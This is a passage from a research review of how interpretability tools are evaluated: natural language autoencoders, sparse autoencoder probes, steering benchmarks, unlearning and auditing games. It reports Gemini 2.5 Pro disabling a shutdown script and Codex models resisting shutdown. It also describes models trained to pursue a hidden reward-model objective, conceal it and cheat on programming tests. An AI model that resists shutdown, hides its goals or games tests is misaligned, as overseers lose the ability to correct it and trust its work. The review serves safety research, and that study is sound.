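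An explanation can also score high by repeating the text that produced the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It scored 0.64. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the current Claude models, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that a score of 0.6 to 0.8 does not by itself imply much insight. The standard NLA in the same study quoted an average of only 2.8 consecutive tokens from the text, so its score did not depend mainly on long quotations.

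### Tests of informativeness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions became more informative during training, using five tasks in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. In one, a judge had to classify a text from the description alone. In another, the model had read roughly 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marked the right answer or always marked a wrong one, and the judge had to work out which.

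Scores improved for all three models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on classification. The NLA for Opus explained less variance than the other two but did best on four of the five tasks, so the reconstruction score is a poor basis for comparing NLAs across models. The team notes that a language model given the original text would probably do well on every task. So although the tests can track an NLA's progress during training, they cannot establish that its descriptions provide information beyond what is in the text.

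Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model cannot report when asked. Both had worked with Anthropic, and one had helped develop the original method. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. This is stronger evidence that the descriptions contribute something. It does not fully rule out the problem with oracles, because training could have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at inferring these things from text it recovers from the activation.

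### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often *confabulate*, making claims that sound plausible but are false. The easiest claims to check are those about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a "substantial" rate of false claims about this text, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes and distrusting single details.

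*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. In other tests, a judge was given only the description and had to classify the source text or pick its true continuation from ten options.

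| Model under study | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support | Classification accuracy | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

So the descriptions were very useful for identifying a text, even though the text didn't support most of their claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained three wrong names. Someone reading only the description would still learn correctly that the passage was about someone's real name.

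The first column overstates the rate of false statements, because a claim can be true without support in the text. If a description of the carrot poem included the claim that the model was about to write "rabbit", a judge who had seen only the first line would have to mark that claim unsupported. The figures also come from open models, and the rate for Claude models could differ.

Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, but they studied different models and used a different measure. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction alone will make the descriptions more truthful.

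### Why a false description can reconstruct well

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. A good score shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can also contain that information. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "the user is lying" whenever a prompt was about insurance claims. The reconstructor would learn to map that sentence to an activation typical of insurance claims, and the score would be high even if nothing in the model represented whether anyone was lying.

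They compare this to the problem of trusting a model's own account of its reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren learn to do. But the attribution graph showed one path that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it could also produce the kind of explanation that people usually give.

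Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the verbalizer does not encode hidden information in its choice or order of words. These tests would not detect the invented insurance example, because the reconstructor would produce the same activation from "the user is being dishonest".

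They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, and false claims related to the topic still helped more than unrelated ones. The reconstructor is therefore a weak check on any individual claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, because one reconstruction score for a whole description can hide which parts are wrong.

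Lek and colleagues trace another weakness to the reward. The reconstructor must output one activation, so its best guess depends on the average of all the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this down to north or south is informative but earns no extra reward, because north and south still average to zero. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. On three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims, though the reward still does not check whether a claim is true.

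### Checks that do not rely on reconstruction

The most serious worry is that a verbalizer could invent thoughts, since nobody can check them against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer might infer more than an activation contains. They argue that it has less information to draw on than an oracle because it receives a single activation and no question. They also checked several of their findings by other means.

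In one check, the researchers returned to the carrot poem, this time with Opus 4.6. The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the intervention might also have promoted that word without changing any plan.

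A second experiment avoided this objection. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that the model used. However, the behavior itself was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

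Other checks compared explanations with separate evidence. When a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. The two methods work so differently that they are unlikely to produce the same error by chance. The NLA output also mentioned deception, which the graph did not confirm.

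In the most convincing case, the descriptions led to a discovery in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it. This made the researchers suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

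No such record exists for a model's belief that it is being tested. The researchers therefore checked whether the NLA's mentions of testing changed when that belief should change. Mentions were more common in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and they rose or fell when the researchers steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test. They stayed the same or became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The NLA flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests.

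The method also missed some cases. In one evaluation, the NLA detected suspicion of being tested less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing, partly because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to those written suspicions did not mention them. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a score of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested. They also report that NLAs helped AI agents find a problem that researchers had planted in a model.

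### Training for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims directly. After normal training, they trained their NLAs for 50 more rounds in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalized claims it could refute. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions avoided errors mainly by becoming vaguer. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so those claims may not have become more accurate.

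They also tracked their test scores during training. All the scores improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method behind a math answer, although reconstruction kept improving. A developer who stopped training at the best reconstruction score would have had an NLA that was less informative on those two tests than an earlier version.

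In one of their tests, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers knew the correct verdict because they had also asked the question without the mark. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised the score on this test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a related 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

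## Comparison with simpler methods on practical tasks

There is a practical reason to use an interpretability tool only if it beats simpler methods, such as reading the model's transcript. To compare them, researchers choose a task with an objective score, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model write about a given subject. They give each method the same data, tune each with similar care, and test them all on new examples.

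The usual competitors are simple. For detection, researchers can ask a language model to classify the text, or train an ordinary probe directly on a model's activations. To change a model's behavior, they can put an instruction in the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the desired behavior), or steer it. The simplest steering vector takes one subtraction:

steering vector = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

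Researchers then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model generates text. None of these methods requires explaining how the model works.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If an SAE's latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few relevant latents should need fewer examples than one that learns a direction from thousands of activation values. Misleading data should also affect it less. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

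For each task, the probes classified texts using Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. The ordinary probes were trained directly on this activation. The SAE probes used sparse probing, with the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The score was the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

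Trying many SAE probes and reporting the one that does best on the test data overstates how well SAEs perform, because some probes score well by chance. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on a separate set of validation examples, and then applies it to the test data. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes as an option. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding an option can lower performance because a method sometimes gets the best validation score by chance.

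The researchers expected SAE probes to help most under difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers much rarer, and flipped up to half the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any level of difficulty.

They also did not perform better on unfamiliar text. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The latent's label was right for English text, but a user who took the label to mean the general concept would have had a poor detector.

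An Anthropic team reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of this kind of advantage can come from a weak baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, as in Anthropic's study, they won on 19.6% of the 60 datasets tested. That fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni's team also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text.

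Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the later ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers improved the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity over that period, but those gains did not clearly carry over to probing.

The most favorable results for SAEs came from inspecting the latents. On a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, one latent's activations often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of a sample of the labels were wrong. In another dataset, the best latent for separating human from AI text responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could separate them without learning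 anything about writing style.

The researchers first noticed both problems by looking at latents, then showed that an ordinary probe could also reveal them. On the mislabeled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe. This is modest evidence that SAEs can suggest what to investigate, even when a simpler method can then reveal the same problems.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, describes a similar disappointment. The team had predicted that a sparse SAE probe would generalize better to unfamiliar data because its parts were interpretable. It tested this by detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes did better and took little compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was also the senior author of Kantamneni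 and colleagues' study, so the two results are not fully independent. The essay mentions one counterexample, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

### AxBench: detecting a concept and writing about it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, which tests the same methods on detecting concepts and on steering in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The concepts come from automatically written labels of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model generates texts that contain it and texts that do not, and the detection task is to tell them apart.

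In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A judge rates the answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contains the concept (*c*), whether it follows the instruction (*i*), and whether it is fluent (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer that contains the concept (2) and reads well (2) but only partly follows the instruction (1) gets an overall score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model gets no credit for only repeating the concept.

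| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

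The scores are averages over two layers in each model. Prompting was the best way to steer. The one-line subtraction was the best detection method in the table, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. The ordinary probe detected concepts almost as well as the subtraction but was nearly useless for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can't necessarily be used to make the model express it.

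SAEs scored low on detection partly because of their labels. AxBench generates its test texts from a latent's label, so a wrong label lowers the latent's score even if it responds consistently to something else. The basic SAE method also did not learn from labeled examples, as the other methods did. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to choose the latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The detection result was still unimpressive, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

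Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results underestimate SAEs. When they used supervision to select and relabel latents, SAEs came close to the LoRA score on AxBench. They also found that latents chosen only for their interpretability had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their new labels. A low L0 did not seem crucial for successful steering, contrary to an earlier study.

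The rebuttal weakens the claim that SAE latents are bad steering vectors. It gives less support to the claim that they are worth using, because LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original results. If an SAE's latents need labeled examples to be useful, the SAE also loses one of its main advantages over a probe.

AxBench favors prompting in one respect, because a model that follows instructions can easily include a subject when asked. Steering could be more useful where a model ignores an instruction or where the instruction would distort the result, but a benchmark of ordinary requests cannot measure that.

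### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers would also like to make a model forget some things, such as how to produce a biological weapon, without harming its other abilities. With an SAE, researchers could try to do this by finding the relevant latents and disabling them. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues, who fixed such latents at chosen values and found this less effective than existing unlearning methods. Google DeepMind also lists unlearning among the tasks on which SAEs did poorly.

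Later work suggests that the scores used for this task also need checking. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity material. These models do worse on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after the training and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They describe the more general methods as working somewhat like a *backdoor*, in which particular inputs switch on a different behavior.

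If that is right, beating an unlearning baseline on WMDP does not show that a method removes knowledge. The comparison between Farrell and colleagues' SAE method and its competitors measures which one suppresses answers with the least damage to other abilities. This is useful to know, but a developer who releases a model's weights needs the knowledge to be gone, because users could try to restore it.

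### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap mainly asked whether a model's own neurons could do the tasks that researchers had used SAEs for. An MLP neuron's activation can serve as a detector, and the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream can serve as a steering vector. Every model already has these neurons, so researchers don't need a dictionary or labeled examples.

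Researchers have to find the right neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose them with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the texts that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of the neuron's contribution to the output. In open models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

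The detection result fits the pattern from 2025. A trained classifier is probably the better choice when labeled examples exist. Neurons are more attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet, and the fair comparison then is with the searches that the neurons beat. One could also ask a language model whether the text is harmful. This would take more compute than reading a few neurons, but prompting did about as well as the best detectors on AxBench.

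Matching trained steering vectors is an achievement for a method that needs no training, but prompting is a higher standard because it outperformed all the trained methods in AxBench.

### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

Based on such comparisons, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in its December 2025 essay that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would now judge its progress by *proxy tasks*, which have an objective result and stand in for a goal researchers cannot yet test.

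The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, to turn out well. A nearer goal might be to identify hidden aims in powerful future systems. Those systems do not exist yet, so researchers can train a current model to have a secret aim and see whether colleagues who do not know the aim can find it. A proxy task like this is good if success on it should make researchers more confident of progress toward the real goal.

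The team thought that a proxy metric such as reconstruction error fails this test. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and developed designs that reduced error at a given sparsity. Looking back, it felt it had learned little in the first six months about its main question, whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. A perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody knew what a reduced but still considerable error implied about what an SAE could do. The team learned far more from trying to use SAEs for probing and unlearning.

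In the retrospective, one team judges its own work, and poor results may have made the earlier scores seem less informative than they were. Still, SAEBench and the artificial benchmarks gave independent evidence that better reconstruction often does not bring other improvements. The team concluded that SAEs did not justify the amount of research the field was devoting to them, not that they were useless.

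The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. In one project it supervised, researchers studying why models make up facts found some latents that were active on people and things familiar to the model and others that were active on unfamiliar ones. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or refuse a simple question it could normally answer. The team also cites work that uncovered a model's hidden goal and work showing that models plan ahead, though the planning result came from transcoders. It argues that researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better by collecting examples of it and training a probe.

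The evidence for this exception is weaker than the evidence against SAE probes. It consists mostly of individual discoveries, and it is hard to tell what researchers would have noticed with other tools in the same time. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed problems in two datasets through SAE latents, but they could have found them with an ordinary probe if they had started with one.

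The team thinks researchers should judge ambitious reverse-engineering, too, by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely it approximates a network. It also advises trying prompting, probing and simple steering before more complicated methods. The best method for suppressing a model's awareness of being tested was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

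### Objections to proxy tasks

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* reviews the essay largely favorably, but its main criticism is that proxy tasks are as open to Goodhart's law as reconstruction scores are. Google DeepMind had itself given the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely.

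The team advises researchers to regularly look for ways success could be misleading, test on different data, and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on someone noticing the problem. If nobody has natural examples of strategic deception to test on, a detector's developers may have no way to discover that success on their task is misleading. The team acknowledges that for some problems the available tasks are so limited that it is usually better to wait for more capable models.

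Another objection is that basic science pays off unpredictably, so a researcher who must connect every project to a measurable task may give up just before an important discovery. The team concedes that this "might be true" and reports internal disagreement about how much undirected work the field needs. It replies that many researchers already prefer such work, so an additional researcher would probably achieve more by being pragmatic. It also admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

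One of the essay's own examples supports the critics. A project from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two, then found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent the character. Only then could they set an objective task, testing whether holding the model to that direction made it more resistant to jailbreaks. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere had it started with a task, but attributes the group's success partly to unusual skill and early access to new models. Lindsey prefers to use tasks as a final check, but his *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic toward research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

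The deepest disagreement is over whether usefulness is evidence of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field cannot pursue both usefulness and understanding, because the measurable goal will gradually displace the other. It claims that natural language autoencoders, its example, achieve neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the description may be invented. The criticism about understanding is fair, given how often such descriptions are false, but the claim that the tools aren't useful goes too far, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with them outperformed baselines on an auditing benchmark.

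*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) provides experimental evidence that researchers can steer a model successfully without learning what the steering direction means. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. If a direction simply stood for one concept, applying it more strongly should produce more of that concept. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the results do not show that ordinary steering vectors do the same.

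### Tasks that test understanding

Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding if researchers use their explanation to make a prediction and then check it. They might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behavior, predict what an ablation will do, or design an input that should fool the model. The team warns against predictions stated only in interpretability terms, such as that a latent is "causally meaningful".

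Its study of a model that resisted being shut down is a simple example. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems when it learned that its computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. From the model's written reasoning, the researchers concluded that the cause was confusion over two conflicting instructions, rather than self-preservation, and that the model sometimes gave priority to the math. They predicted that a clearer prompt would solve the problem, and when they told Gemini that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

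The successful prediction is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but it does not fully establish that confusion was the cause. A more forceful instruction might also overcome a weak preference for staying on. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model. The original researchers also reached their explanation without looking inside Gemini, so the study is a success for testing explanations, but not for mechanistic interpretability in particular.

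In another project, researchers studied what changes inside a language model when developers train it to reason at length. They compared the model before and after this training and found that the two versions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider. The earlier version could continue well from that point, which suggested that it could already backtrack and had mainly needed to learn when to do so. To test this, the researchers had the earlier version write the answers and used the trained model only to determine when to backtrack. A steering vector then triggered the backtracking. This combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The test is more demanding than steering toward a concept, because the hybrid probably would not have worked if the researchers had been wrong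 about what the training changed.

### Actionability as a criterion for research

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes a standard for the whole field. Under this standard, research is *actionable* if its insights inform decisions that serve a purpose outside interpretability and that people would not have made otherwise. The purpose could be safety, better performance, or helping a doctor decide when to trust a diagnosis.

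They rate research on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. *Validation* is how well researchers have tested whether the action helps. Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit rates low on both, although others have built on it. Methods for editing facts in a model's weights rate high on both, as does a study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from an AI system and taught them to human players.

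This standard is broader than Google DeepMind's, under which proxy tasks mainly help a team decide whether its own project is making progress toward a safe future. Orgad and colleagues want reviewers and readers to judge published work by what it enables. They blame the lack of practical results partly on incentives, because journals and conferences accept papers that introduce new methods without requiring an application and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as not actionable enough.

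The definition alone would be easy to meet. A company might change a model because of an SAE finding and get a worse result than a new prompt would have given, yet the finding would still have informed a decision. Orgad and colleagues address this in their checklist, under which a method should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across settings and seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact. It should also be tested on large models and realistic data. SAE probes would have failed the first requirement in 2025, and ReFT-r1 would have failed it for steering, even though Orgad and colleagues cite the broader family of methods it belongs to as a success for interpretability.

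Like Google DeepMind, they do not require every project to have an immediate application, and they defend exploratory work as necessary. Readers therefore cannot use their checklist to tell whether an exploratory result is promising or a dead end, but the checklist makes it harder to present such a result as a practical advance before anyone has compared it with a simpler method.

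## Auditing games with planted problems

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a problem into a model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows the correct answer, so researchers have the ground truth that they lack for ordinary models. Researchers can estimate how much each tool helps by giving investigators different tools.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

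Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users would not want it. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters.

The researchers first trained Haiku on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases in conversations while concealing why. They left the other five out of this second stage, but Haiku acted on those as well. This is good evidence that the training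 produced a general objective, because a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on the other five biases.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this:

| Team | What it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | SAE latents | Both quickly found latents related to reward-model bias and uncovered the objective |
| One team | Training data and unrestricted sampling, but no SAE | Uncovered the objective by choosing how the model's answers began |
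| One team | Ordinary chat access | Did not find the objective |

The winning team without an SAE began the model's answer with text made to look like a private scratchpad, including a reminder not to mention something, and let the model continue. An SAE was therefore not necessary to win. The losing team lacked several kinds of access, so we cannot tell from the game which of them it needed most. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

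Afterwards, the researchers tested eight techniques, already knowing the objective. Analyzing the training data and examining SAE latents worked best, although a keyword search was useful only to someone who already knew what to look for. Getting the model to write as someone other than the assistant also looked promising. These tests show what each technique can reveal, but people who know the answer will recognize a clue more easily than a team that doesn't.

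### When the tool has seen the training data

In July 2025 Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered Haiku, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the invented study.

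The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for documents that reveal the problem. If so, comparing an agent that has this SAE with one that can only chat does not isolate the benefit of looking inside the model, because the first agent also benefits indirectly from the training data. A fairer baseline would let the second agent search the same data. The distinction matters in practice because a real problem may have no document that describes it, or may come from a few examples that nobody would think to look for.

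In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training their tools on general text without the invented study. The tools were an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which, as described earlier, turns activations into English. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the 2025 game. To win, it had to establish that the altered Haiku knew its odd habits exploited documented reward-model biases, not just list the habits.

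According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the answer mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the habits, and it did not reliably help agents in any version of the game.

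The NLA had some advantages that an auditor might not have with an unfamiliar model. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor using that layer could have missed the connection. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favors a tool that puts such evidence into words.

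The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. It could have drawn on that knowledge rather than on the activation it was describing. This weakens the evidence that NLAs read activations accurately, but not the evidence that they are useful, because a developer could also start a verbalizer from a copy of a suspect model.

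In these audits, agents that could search only the pretraining text, which included the invented study, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and searched there, and an NLA helped them. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the NLA gave them no further benefit. The value of an interpretability tool therefore depends on what else the auditor has and where the auditor thinks to look.

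All these audits used the same planted objective. Running an agent many times measures how consistently it finds that objective, but not how well the same tools would find a different one. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the altered model for outside researchers to test, but measuring performance on other problems requires other models.

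### AuditBench and its 56 altered models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They trained each behavior into four models, using every combination of two ways to teach it and two ways to discourage confession:

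- To teach a behavior, they used either example conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it.
- To discourage confession, they either trained the model on answers that gave nothing away or also penalized answers that confessed. Penalizing confessions worked better.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

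With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools did not look inside the model at all. Each used another language model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Have the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choose how the model's answer begins | 51.6% |
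| None | 35.5% |
| Steer the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The results for tools that use a model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained it. There were five such tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and a readout of the words that a middle layer seems to favor. This is how their average success rate compared with chat alone:

| How the model learned the behavior | Were confessions penalized? | Difference, in percentage points |
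|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | +6.7 |
| Conversations | No | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Yes | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Yes | −3.8 |

The tools differed more than these averages show. In the first group, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, compared with 40% for chat. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the strongest, while SAEs helped little in any of the four groups.

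SAEs did help in individual cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat and in eight with an SAE, where latents about regulation and government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. However, on the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two of the prompt-writing tools.

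A useful clue did not always lead to the right answer. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected results, the SAE displayed latents about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. A low success rate can therefore mean that a tool gives poor evidence or that the agent uses good evidence badly. The agent, Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model even when the study appeared, so a more capable one might get more from the same tools.

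The prompt-writing tools also benefited from how the researchers had planted the behaviors. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned the behavior from documents, probably because such models tended to reproduce text like those documents. Tools did much worse on models that had learned from conversations and been penalized for confessing, where no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark made only of document-trained models would have greatly overstated what auditors can do.

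### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

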